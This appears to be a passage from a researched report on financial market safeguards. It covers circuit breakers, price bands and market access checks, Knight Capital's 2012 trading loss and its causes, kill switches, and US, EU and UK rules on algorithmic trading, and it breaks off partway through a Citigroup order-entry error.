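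The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The volatility of quoted prices fell soon after trading resumed, to about the level of other volatile days that spring. After most of the halts, more stocks hit their upper bands than their lower ones, which suggests that buyers had returned. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, also reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that selling pressure eased after the halts.

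Exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, and the Working Group's advisers included the trading firms Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street and Virtu. But a separate study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, reached a similar but more guarded conclusion. It found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after stocks reopened, though trading volume also rose and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest.

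Nobody knows what the market would have done without the halts, because they covered every stock and left none for comparison. They seem to have given buyers some time, but they did not determine where prices went next. On 12 March the market recovered a little after the halt and then fell further, while on 18 March it fell and then rallied.

### Does a coming halt pull prices towards it?

Some economists think a limit can cause the fall it is meant to prevent, because traders rush to sell before trading stops. The SEC's staff looked for this magnet effect in the halts of October 1997, with mixed results.

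At the start of 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt for a 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5 percent, triggering the halt, and reached 7 percent within ten minutes of reopening. On 7 January it hit both limits again, the second within a minute or two of reopening, and the day's trading lasted about a quarter of an hour. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

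The two limits were too close together. Once the market had fallen 5 percent, another 2 percentage points would end trading for the day, so investors had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. China's weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large investors also pushed prices down, and stocks kept falling for much of January after the breaker was removed. Since individual investors did most of the trading in China, the rush to sell did not depend on algorithms.

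Two theoretical models support the effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that traders may bring their orders forward when they fear a halt, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing model investors who have borrowed to buy stocks. As the limit approaches, these investors reduce their holdings because they cannot adjust them once the market closes.

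Studies of price limits on individual stocks have produced mixed results. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) found that prices in Taiwan accelerated as they approached the upper daily limit, a pattern called the magnet effect, but found only weak evidence of it at the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain.

The length of the interruption may explain much of the difference. A Taiwanese stock could be stuck at its limit for the rest of the day, while a Spanish stock that reached its limit went into an auction of a few minutes. China's 7 percent limit ended the day's trading, as did New York's 550-point limit in 1997. The evidence for a magnet effect in New York was stronger at the 550-point limit than at the 350-point limit.

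The American halts of 2020 lasted only 15 minutes, and the next limit, which the index never reached, was another 6 percentage points down. On 16 March the market hit the first limit one second after opening, which left no time for a magnet effect during regular trading. The fall on 18 March is a better test because it was gradual. In the minutes before that day's halt, the number of shares available at the best prices was close to January's level for most types of stock. If traders had been rushing to get out, fewer shares should have been available. A short pause with plenty of room before the next limit probably attracts prices very little, but the threat of closing for the day may attract them strongly.

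### What the halts leave to the firm

Price bands and market-wide halts apply equally to people and programs. A retiree selling 50 shares by phone faces the same $47.50 limit as a program selling 50,000. The rules do not change an algorithm's scope, since a program can choose what to trade, when and at what price after a pause, just as it could before.

Price bands and halts do not limit how many shares a program can trade either. In the example of the stock that slid to $37 in an hour, a program could have sold any number of shares along the way. During the halts of March 2020, most exchanges still accepted new orders and held them for the reopening.

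The halts restrict only the speed of trading, and only during extreme price moves. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), by the exchanges that run the plan, reports 10,763 pauses in 2025, up from 8,787 in 2024. About 65 percent of the 2025 pauses were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more. The roughly 1,000 largest companies together had about 0.4 pauses a day, or around 100 in the year. At that rate, a program trading one large company's shares would encounter a pause about once in ten years.

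Market-wide halts are even rarer, and the four in 2020 lasted an hour in total. On 4 April 2025 the S&P 500 fell 6 percent after the US government announced new tariffs, but trading continued because a halt requires a fall of 7 percent.

A market-wide halt gives a firm's staff time to switch off a program but does not require them to do so. On 6 May 2010 the S&P 500 fell more than 8 percent below the previous day's close, so the present rules would have halted trading in stocks and index futures that afternoon. The halt might well have prevented the worst prices. The algorithm that was selling 75,000 futures contracts would have paused, but when trading resumed it could have continued with the same instructions and still no price limit.

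### Do firms change their programs because of halts?

A rule that rarely stops a program could still affect how firms design it. A firm that might be unable to sell for 15 minutes has a reason to hold less stock or borrow less money. Investors in Chen and colleagues' model do this, but only as the limit approaches, when their selling does the most damage. If firms kept positions smaller all the time because of possible halts, their programs would have less authority over position size, and a count of pauses would not capture this.

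There is better evidence that firms adjust their quotes and message handling. When the exchanges proposed narrower bands for the first 15 minutes of trading, their data suggested that the number of stocks entering a limit state in that period could rise from 1.3 to 5.5 a day. The exchanges thought the increase would be smaller because firms would quickly adapt their systems to quote inside the new bands. The SEC accepted this, but it was only a forecast. In 2025 there were still about 60 limit states and seven pauses in an average opening period. These are counts of events rather than stocks, so they can't be used to check the forecast.

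Firms also have to prepare their systems for halts. MIAX's *Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing and Member Designation Standards* (2026) reminds certain members that they must take part in an annual test. The Working Group had recommended that firms confirm they can process the messages that stop and restart trading, and can then send orders "consistent with their usual trading behavior". Such tests are meant to get programs trading normally again, not to make them trade less. The halts of March 2020 also helped firms learn to resume trading. Some were initially unsure how different exchanges would treat their orders, but stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt, partly because firms had learned from the first three.

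The bands may even encourage firms to leave programs running. On 6 May 2010, some firms stopped trading because they feared that exchanges would cancel one side of their trades. The SEC argued in 2019 that preventing wildly mispriced trades would reduce this risk and so make market makers more willing to trade. It did not show that any firm had relaxed its own controls for this reason, but trading firms clearly did not regard the bands as a burden. Citadel Securities, Jane Street, Virtu and several others signed a letter supporting the permanent plan. In 1999, by contrast, large brokers had asked the SEC to abolish the collar on index arbitrage, which did interfere with their trading. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver says it wants to extend coordinated halts to the hours before the market opens.

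Overnight trading is a further test of whether safeguards make more automation acceptable. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that major US exchanges are extending their hours from 6 December 2026, mostly to serve investors overseas. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) introduces price bands between 9:00 p.m. and 4:00 a.m. that are much looser than the daytime ones. If a stock closes at $50 and last trades at $52 before 7:45 p.m., it can trade anywhere between $40 and $62.40 all night. Reaching a limit does not automatically pause trading, though the listing exchange can halt the stock until the session ends.

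In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges admit that the bands could keep some prices from adjusting to news, but they consider protection against bad trades more important when few people are trading. The bands will make it safer to leave a program running at night. But the SEC had approved overnight trading on several exchanges months before it approved the bands, so the bands did not persuade it to allow the longer hours. Private trading systems were also open at night already, with their own 20 percent limits.

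## How did Knight Capital lose $460 million with risk checks already required by law?

Price bands and halts take effect at the exchange, after prices have moved. The market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, applies earlier and requires a broker to check every order automatically before sending it to market, and to block any that would take the broker or a customer past a set limit. Knight Capital, one of the largest stock traders in the United States, had been subject to the rule for just over a year when one of its programs malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. In 45 minutes the program built positions that cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight had several limits in place that morning, but none could stop the program from sending orders.

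### Trading in a broker's name

Only brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so a hedge fund that wants to trade there has to use a broker's identification code. Usually the fund's orders pass through the broker's computers first, which takes time. By 2010 some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's code, which was called sponsored access. Some of these brokers ran no checks on the orders beforehand, which traders called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for every trade, but it might not know about the trading as it happened and could not control it.

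The SEC proposed a rule against naked access on 13 January 2010 and adopted it on 3 November, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The flash crash happened between those dates. The SEC cited the crash in the final rule but made only narrow changes to the January proposal.

Smaller accidents had worried the SEC. Its proposal, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), described a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan who meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. In September 2008, mistaken orders from a single firm briefly cut Google's share price by 93 percent. A year later, Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss because another broker, trading through it, had gone far over its credit limit. The exchange had sent Southwest alerts during the day, but the trading continued until the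 close.

The SEC also described a worse hypothetical case, in which a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes. In that time, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Nearly all of the 47 letters the SEC received supported the rule's aim. Angel and colleagues also supported it in a paper Knight had commissioned, and they pointed out that no market-wide system existed for dealing with a computer meltdown in progress.

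### What the rule required

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC's final rule, covers any broker with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, whether the broker is trading for customers or for itself. The broker's checks have to reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The checks can examine orders one at a time or look at all the orders sent over a short period.

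The broker must also set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and reject orders that would exceed them. Orders count toward these limits as soon as the broker sends them, before they trade. Suppose a firm has a limit of $500 million, holds $480 million of stock and has another $15 million of buy orders waiting in the market. If a program tries to buy $10 million more, the check must block the order, because the firm would hold $505 million if all the orders were filled. A check that counted only completed trades would let it pass. The SEC allowed firms to count waiting orders at a discount if they could show that many would never trade.

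The broker has to control these checks itself, with a few exceptions, and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

The SEC required controls that were "reasonably designed" for each firm's business, but it did not set the amounts. It thought the serious gap was naked access, and that existing controls would often be enough for firms trading for themselves or handling customers' orders in the traditional way. It therefore expected established brokers like Knight to change very little, a forecast close to the no-effect hypothesis.

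Firms originally had to comply by 14 July 2011. Three industry groups asked for more time to set up the credit and capital limits, and the SEC (2011) postponed some of the requirements until 30 November 2011, eight months before Knight's loss.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight opened in 1995 and built its business on filling orders for discount brokers, as Knight Capital Group (2012) told a House subcommittee six weeks before the loss. By then the firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. It handled 29 percent of trading by individual investors in early 2012, according to Financial Planning's *Knight's Shining Armor*.

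The New York Stock Exchange wanted some of that business back. On 1 August 2012 it launched the Retail Liquidity Program, a way of trading small investors' orders. Gandel (2012), in *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes*, noted that the exchange meant it partly to take orders away from Knight. The SEC had approved the program only on 3 July. Knight's customers wanted to take part, so Knight had to change its software.

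The fullest account of what followed is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order settling its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The change affected SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To buy 1,000 shares, for example, it might send ten orders for 100 shares each. A counter added up the shares bought, and SMARS stopped when the total reached 1,000.

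SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. After that, Power Peg no longer detected when an order had been filled, and Knight missed the fault because it didn't retest the function. If switched on, Power Peg would keep buying after it had bought the 1,000 shares.

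Seven years later, Knight's programmers reused an old flag to mark orders for the exchange's new program. The flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to replace the Power Peg code at the same time, so that the flag would start the new code.

SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, and a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and no second person checked it. The flag now triggered the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

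### 45 minutes on 1 August

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., when orders that some customers had sent for early trading caused one of Knight's systems to start sending automatic e-mails. The e-mails named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not set them up as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

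In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server. Power Peg began to fill them and didn't stop. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers had all their shares, but it did not pass this on to SMARS.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, perhaps because it was the most recent change. That left the old code on all eight servers, so more customer orders set off Power Peg.

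By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. It averaged roughly 19,000 trades for each of the 212 customer orders, and nearly 1,500 trades a second. It had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it did not own and would have to buy back.

Trading on this scale pushed prices up where Knight was buying and down where it was selling. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight then had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold, losing about 7 percent of the positions' total value.

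Knight first announced a loss of $440 million, or about $10 million a minute, as Popper (2012) reported in the New York Times. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, put the trading loss at $457.6 million, or $468.1 million with legal and professional costs. The firm's pre-tax profit for 2011 was $187 million.

The safeguards that exchanges had added after the flash crash did little for Knight. Circuit breakers halted at least six stocks, according to Financial Advisor's *Knight Market Making Unit Had Technical Issue in Early Swings*. The New York exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, as City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported. Shares of Wizzard Software, one of the affected companies, had jumped from $3.50 to $14.76. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said the new measures had helped to limit the damage,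 in a statement republished by the law firm CMS (2012). That may well be true for other investors, but the breakers responded to price, and Knight's program could buy millions of shares of a stock without moving its price enough to trigger one.

Knight wanted the exchanges to cancel many more of its trades. The SEC refused to depart from the cancellation rules adopted after the flash crash, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012). Knight therefore bore the cost of its mistake, which probably gave other firms a stronger reason to check their software than any fine could have.

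### Why none of the limits worked

Knight did have risk controls, some of them automatic. The SEC's order describes why each one failed to stop the router.

| Control | What it did | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on incoming orders | Looked for errors before an order reached SMARS | The 212 customer orders were genuine, and SMARS multiplied them afterwards |
| Price cap | Kept an order within 9.5 percent of the best price when it arrived | Did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as these had |
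| Account limit | Capped the account that received the extra shares at $2 million | Had no connection to the system that sent orders |
| Position monitor | Showed staff what the firm held | Relied on a person to notice a problem and act |
| Automatic shutdown | Stopped some of one trading group's strategies when they lost too much | Did not cover SMARS |

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where it temporarily put shares that its systems could not match to a customer's order, and the unwanted shares went there. If the positions grew at an even pace, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, and the account went over its limit in less than a second. But no program compared new orders with the limit, so under ESMA's distinction it was neither a hard block, which would have stopped an order, nor a soft block, which would have warned someone.

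Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders, although the rule plainly required one. Assuming the same even pace, even a generous limit of $500 million would have stopped the router in less than three and a half minutes, with positions about one-thirteenth as large as those Knight ended up with. The SEC suggested a simpler check, which was to compare the orders that left SMARS with those that had entered it. This would have exposed the fault even sooner, as soon as the program sent an order for a 1,001st share for a customer who wanted 1,000.

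The position monitor, called PMON, worked only after trades had taken place. It did not sound an alarm or display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them by heart. It also fell behind and showed wrong figures when trading was heavy.

Even so, senior staff saw a large position building up in the account when the market opened. The SEC's hypothetical accident of 2010 went unnoticed for two minutes, whereas Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly but took most of an hour to stop the program. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. They also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They may have been reluctant to disconnect SMARS before they understood the problem, because doing so would have interrupted service to customers. While they looked for the cause, the positions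 grew by almost $150 million a minute.

SMARS was meant only to divide up customers' orders after the customers had decided what to buy. But nothing limited how much it could trade if it malfunctioned, and staff had no quick way to revoke its access. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it had given one to some of its trading strategies. It may have thought a router needed less protection because a router normally takes no risk of its own.

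### How Knight concluded that it complied

Knight had examined its controls before the rule took effect in July 2011 and decided they were good enough. Compliance staff, traders and technologists listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed they worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or consider that PMON could not block an order.

The rule required a written description of the controls, but Knight's was incomplete. The first full draft, in September 2011, left out the Electronic Trading Group, one of the firm's largest sources of orders. Knight did not add another important trading desk until July 2012, although that desk had been sending erroneous orders in the preceding months. Reviewers spent much of their time correcting the description before they could judge the controls. They also disagreed about whether some of the firm's procedures required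 them to evaluate controls or only to confirm that they existed.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, signed the certificate the rule required. He did not notice a drafting mistake: it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar mistake, and all of them believed the firm was following the rule. The SEC counted the wording as a violation, but a correctly worded certificate would not have prevented the loss in August, because the people signing it did not know about the gaps in Knight's controls.

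Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it tested its emergency systems over a weekend with made-up market data. On Monday morning a trading desk was still using that data to set its prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then limited the desk's system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a reminder about test data to a checklist. These repairs were sensible, but Knight did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders for some other reason. The SEC found that the firm had reacted narrowly to earlier incidents, preventing only "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

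The SEC had an interest in blaming the firm instead of its own rule, and some of its findings went beyond what a broker could easily have read in the market access rule in 2011. A careful firm might not have realized, for example, that the rule required a second technician to check a server. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, pointed out that the SEC had never issued formal guidance on the rule. It also said that the findings on installing and testing software resembled Regulation SCI, a separate set of requirements that the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted, and that would not have applied to most brokers.

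Knight had no capital limit, however, even though the rule explicitly required brokers to reject orders that would breach one. Obeying the rule would have made the accident much smaller, so a lack of legal requirements doesn't explain the size of the loss. In the eight months between the postponed deadline and the accident, nobody outside the firm made it comply. Exchanges had begun to enforce the rule, and Nasdaq had settled a case with the broker Jefferies in December 2011, but the SEC did not bring its first case under it until after Knight's loss.

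Knight's experience is good evidence for the no-effect hypothesis, at least for the rule's first year. The SEC had expected established brokers to find their existing controls mostly sufficient, and Knight reached that conclusion about its own. But Knight is only one firm, and any firm whose limits blocked a runaway program that year would have had no disaster to investigate.

### The rescue

Knight could not have survived the loss on its own for long. Its auditor wrote that the loss raised "substantial doubt" about whether the firm could continue, according to a filing by Knight Capital Group. On 6 August, Jefferies, Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel and TD Ameritrade agreed to invest $400 million in exchange for preferred shares that they could convert into ordinary ones at $1.50 each. Converting the shares would give the six firms 73 percent of the company, as Times Colonist's *Knight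 given lifeline after stock glitch* reported.

Two of the rescuers, Stifel and TD Ameritrade, were also customers and had good reason to want Knight's systems running again. In the previous quarter, Stifel had sent Knight 38 percent of its market orders in New York-listed stocks, and TD Ameritrade had sent 9 percent. Joyce said in a Knight Capital Group (2012) statement that the firm was "getting back to business as usual".

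A JP Morgan analyst quoted in Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* predicted that Knight would eventually break up. Instead, in December 2012 Knight agreed to merge with Getco, a high-speed trading firm that had taken part in the rescue, and on 1 July 2013 the two became KCG Holdings. Getco's chief executive, Daniel Coleman, ran the new company, and Joyce left within days, elEconomista reported.

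The SEC settled its case against Knight on 16 October 2013 for a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of Knight's trading loss. In the SEC's announcement (2013), Daniel Hawke, one of its enforcement chiefs, said brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned.

The settlement also required Knight to hire an independent consultant, which probably affected its programs more than the money it paid. The consultant had to review how the firm wrote and installed software, how it controlled its routers, how staff responded to emergencies, and whether capital limits for the whole firm would block orders automatically. Knight had to carry out the consultant's recommendations or agree on alternatives, and the consultant then had to certify the result. If the process worked as the SEC intended, Knight's programs could no longer build up positions without limit, and staff had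 clearer instructions for switching them off.

### Did the merged firm automate less?

Knight did not visibly narrow the scope of its trading programs after the loss. In its annual report for 2012, written some months later, the firm said it carried out the "vast majority" of its market making with automated models. It credited technology with helping it to "increase trading automation" and promised to keep investing in technology. It also mentioned several measures to strengthen its controls, so it evidently saw no conflict between stronger controls and more automation.

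A year later, KCG Holdings' *Form 10-K* repeated the phrase about increasing automation almost unchanged, but described the automated part of market making as the "majority" instead of the "vast majority". The wording probably changed because the company had changed. The accounts now treated Getco as the buyer, and the merged firm traded a wider range of products, including bonds, currencies and commodities. People could instead have taken back some of the work, but one adjective in an annual report is weak evidence either way.

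Other signs suggest that the business carried on much as before. When the merger closed, KCG Holdings expected "limited changes" to its products and services in the near term, according to an announcement carried by Mondo Visione. It also became the largest designated market maker on the New York exchange, responsible for about 1,551 securities, as GETCO and Knight Capital Group (2013) announced. Designated market makers succeeded the specialists who had struggled to open their stocks in October 1987. In late 2013 the company was paying the costs of cutting its workforce. Mergers often lead to job cuts, so these don't prove that programs replaced people, but they are hard to reconcile with a return to trading by hand.

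Competition gave Knight little choice but to keep its trading automated. Both annual reports describe shrinking gaps between buying and selling prices, and rivals that stayed profitable by automating more of their work. A market maker that put people back in charge of each trade would have been slower than those rivals and had higher costs. Knight's customers did not insist on human control either. On the day of the accident, Knight told them to send their orders to other firms, and its competitors for those orders also relied heavily on automated trading.

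## Did kill switches and order checks after Knight limit what algorithms may do?

Knight Capital's staff had no quick way to stop the program that malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The obvious remedy was a kill switch, which cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. US exchanges soon offered several, and regulators in the United States and Europe wrote or proposed rules on how firms should test, check and stop their programs. These measures made programs easier to stop and caught some very large mistakes. But firms mostly set their own limits, sometimes far above what their programs normally traded, and there is little sign that the limits blocked trades anyone wanted to make.

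### Who can stop a program

A trader can trigger a kill switch by hand, or a computer can trigger it when the firm exceeds a limit on how fast it sends orders, the size of its position or its losses that day. According to Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago thought such limits and a kill switch could have reduced Knight's loss.

The trading firm, its broker and the exchange can each have a kill switch. The firm knows what each program is supposed to do and can shut off one while the rest keep running, but its switch may depend on the same faulty systems as the program. A broker can cut off a client but sees only the orders the client sends through it. An exchange's switch works even if the firm's computers have failed, but the exchange sees only the trades in its own market.

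The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The NASDAQ Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2014) describes a free, optional kill switch that Nasdaq offered for stock trading from March 2014. A firm chooses a limit on its exposure from completed trades. If the limit is $200 million, Nasdaq e-mails the firm at $100 million, $150 million, $170 million, $180 million and $190 million. Above $200 million, Nasdaq accepts no new orders from the firm and cancels its open ones, except orders for an auction that is about to start, which nobody may cancel at that point. To resume trading, the firm has to explain to Nasdaq what set off the switch and why it is safe to continue.

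The switch counts only completed trades, whereas checks under the market access rule also count orders still waiting in the market, so the switch acts later and serves as a backup. A firm can also raise its limit during the day. Each exchange counts separately, so a firm with a $200 million limit at each of ten exchanges could build up $2 billion of positions before the last one cut it off.

Stopping a program can cause losses. Suppose a market maker's program buys $20 million of stocks and hedges them by selling index futures. If the firm shuts the program off when it has sold only $5 million of futures, the firm is left with $15 million of unhedged stock. A 2 percent fall in the market would then cost the firm $300,000. Cancelling open orders may also remove the ones that would have reduced the position.

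A shutdown can hurt other traders too, as firms' automatic pauses did in the flash crash. In a statement in the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), Heath Tarbert, then the agency's chairman, listed the sudden disappearance of a market maker's orders among the disruptions that futures exchanges should guard against, along with mistyped orders and floods of messages.

### A compulsory switch becomes optional

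On 28 September 2012 the stock exchanges and FINRA sent the SEC proposals they had worked out with brokers and trading firms, including Goldman Sachs, Citadel, Jane Street and Virtu. This Industry Working Group (2012) wanted every exchange to track each broker's exposure and automatically shut off any broker that exceeded its limit. The limits would have been compulsory, but each broker would have helped set its own and could have raised it after a review.

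The group proposed adding up the value of a firm's positions in all stocks, whether it owned the shares or owed them. A firm that buys 100 shares at $10 and sells 40 of them has a position of $600. If it also sells short 100 shares of another company at $5 and buys back 20, that adds $400, for a total of $1,000. This method suits an accident like Knight's because it adds the $3.5 billion of stock that Knight had bought to the $3.15 billion that it owed, for a total of $6.65 billion. Subtracting one from the other would give only $350 million.

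The SEC held a roundtable on market technology four days later. In its agenda, the SEC asked who had the authority to correct errors as they happened, and whether computers could do it. Almost everyone supported kill switches, but SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry's trade association, reports no consensus on how to set them up. Anna Ewing of Nasdaq warned against thinking of them as "the big red easy button", according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012).

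Much of the disagreement was about whether a person should decide when to cut off a firm's trading. The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012) reported that Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, thought automatic switches could do more harm than manual ones because they are software and can malfunction too. Citadel's representative wanted firms to have a manual switch with its own connection to the exchange. Steinberg preferred exchanges to sometimes talk to a firm before cutting it off. That would have been expensive for Knight, whose positions would have grown by about $1.5 billion during a ten-minute conversation.

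Another speaker said the decision to stop processing orders was a commercial one for each firm. SEC chair Mary Schapiro disagreed, because the decision also affected market integrity and people's confidence in the market.

The exchanges nevertheless left the decision to the firms. Steinberg had warned that firms would "be reluctant to systemically cut themselves off from the market", which implied that they would set limits too high to work when needed. NYSE MKT, a sister exchange of the New York Stock Exchange, repeated this concern in a December 2013 filing that the SEC (2013) published. It then proposed optional tools with limits that each firm could set and change during the day. Firms would first be able to block or cancel their orders in bulk, and automatic blocking would come later.

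The New York Stock Exchange planned identical tools. Compliance Week reported in early 2014 that BATS, a rival exchange, already had a kill switch, and the SEC (2015) approved another optional one for Nasdaq's options market. Firms that used these switches could stop their programs more easily, but the exchanges had imposed no new size limit on firms that didn't want one.

### Rules for exchanges and rules for trading firms

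Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in November 2014, requires exchanges, clearing agencies and the largest alternative trading platforms to test their systems, keep them reliable and report breakdowns. It does not cover trading firms, and it covers brokers only if they run one of those platforms, so it would not have applied to the order router that ruined Knight.

In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers. It withdrew that proposal in June 2025, according to LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025). The SEC withdrew fourteen proposals at once, and any new attempt would require a new proposal and another round of public comment, according to the law firm Proskauer's note *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*.

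The CFTC's Regulation Automated Trading would have gone further in the futures market. The version proposed in December 2015 required automatic checks on orders at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. Some firms that traded only their own money would have had to register with the CFTC and, if it asked, hand over their source code without a subpoena. In 2016 the CFTC reduced the three layers to two, one at the exchange and one at either the firm or the broker.

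The CFTC's commissioners voted 3 to 2 on 25 June 2020 to withdraw its Reg AT plan, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), from FIA, the futures industry's trade association. That December the CFTC instead adopted three short principles that require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, check all electronic orders automatically, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles place no direct duties on trading firms.

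European law places the main duties on the trading firm. RTS 6, a set of EU technical standards that has applied since January 2018, requires firms to test their algorithms and, before releasing a new one, to set limits on what it may trade. Article 12 requires a kill switch that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on every market it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, information that Knight's staff had lacked. Under Article 15, a strategy must shut off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

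The UK kept RTS 6 after it left the EU. The FCA also expects firms to keep an inventory of all their trading algorithms. A good inventory lists each algorithm's purpose, who may operate it and which limits apply.

### The argument over Regulation Automated Trading

The CFTC received 100 comment letters on its plan over three rounds. Many commenters objected to the source-code requirement, which Tarbert called the most problematic part of the plan. A trading firm's source code shows how the firm makes money, and Commissioner Brian Quintenz thought taking it without a subpoena was probably unconstitutional.

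Tarbert also argued that a fixed list of checks goes out of date. The CFTC had drawn up its list in 2015, and by 2020 futures trading volume had grown by more than half. Exchanges knew their systems better than the CFTC did and had good reason to protect them. Quintenz believed that exchanges and firms already controlled most of the risks out of self-interest, so the new principles only wrote existing practice into law.

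An industry survey gives Quintenz some support. In replies to an earlier CFTC request for comment, every trading firm that responded limited the size of its orders and how often a program could repeat itself. Every broker that responded had a kill switch or something similar, according to Markets Media's *Futures Industry Responds CFTC Concept Release*. But firms with poor controls had little reason to answer such a survey.

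Rostin Behnam, who voted against the withdrawal, cited trading in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on dollar interest rates. In September and October 2019, this trading reportedly generated ten times the usual volume of data. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders. Behnam agreed with this response but thought compulsory limits on messages could have prevented the episode. He also complained that the principles were only three sentences long and required nothing new.

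Dan Berkovitz, the other commissioner who opposed the withdrawal, conceded that parts of the plan "may have been a bridge too far". But he argued that orders need checks at several stages, including at the firm that creates them. Knight's accident supports his argument, because the fault was inside the firm, and an exchange cannot tell that a client wanted only 1,000 shares when the firm's router keeps buying more. The dispute over source code had little to do with such checks, and the CFTC could have dropped the source code requirement and kept the rest.

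### Ten firms in the UK

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how controls work under RTS 6 at ten firms of various sizes that trade their own money. It drew on their latest self-assessments and supporting documents, data requests and meetings. All ten had adequate automatic checks on orders. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

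The firms released new algorithms slowly, sending small pilot trades to the live market and examining the results before going further. Many applied the same review before letting an existing algorithm into a new market, even if it had traded elsewhere for years. Some required a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm, however small.

The weaknesses were mostly in paperwork and staff knowledge. Some firms had outdated policies or had not recorded who was responsible for the checks. At some, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge how they traded. Some tested their algorithms under too few market conditions, and firms that used vendors' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, says the regulator used attestations, or formal assurances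 about improvements, with two of the ten firms. The regulator had made no further data requests by September 2025.

The results are better than Knight's record would suggest, but they don't show that the checks would stop a serious accident. The FCA relied heavily on documents the firms had prepared, and Knight's review of its own controls had also been favorable. The FCA did not publish the firms' limits, so outsiders cannot compare them with normal trading.

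### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European stocks but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. This created orders worth $444 billion in 349 stocks, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). A price feed was down, so the system multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the index price of about $7,684. The trader checked the result, saw −58,000,000 and thought it was right.

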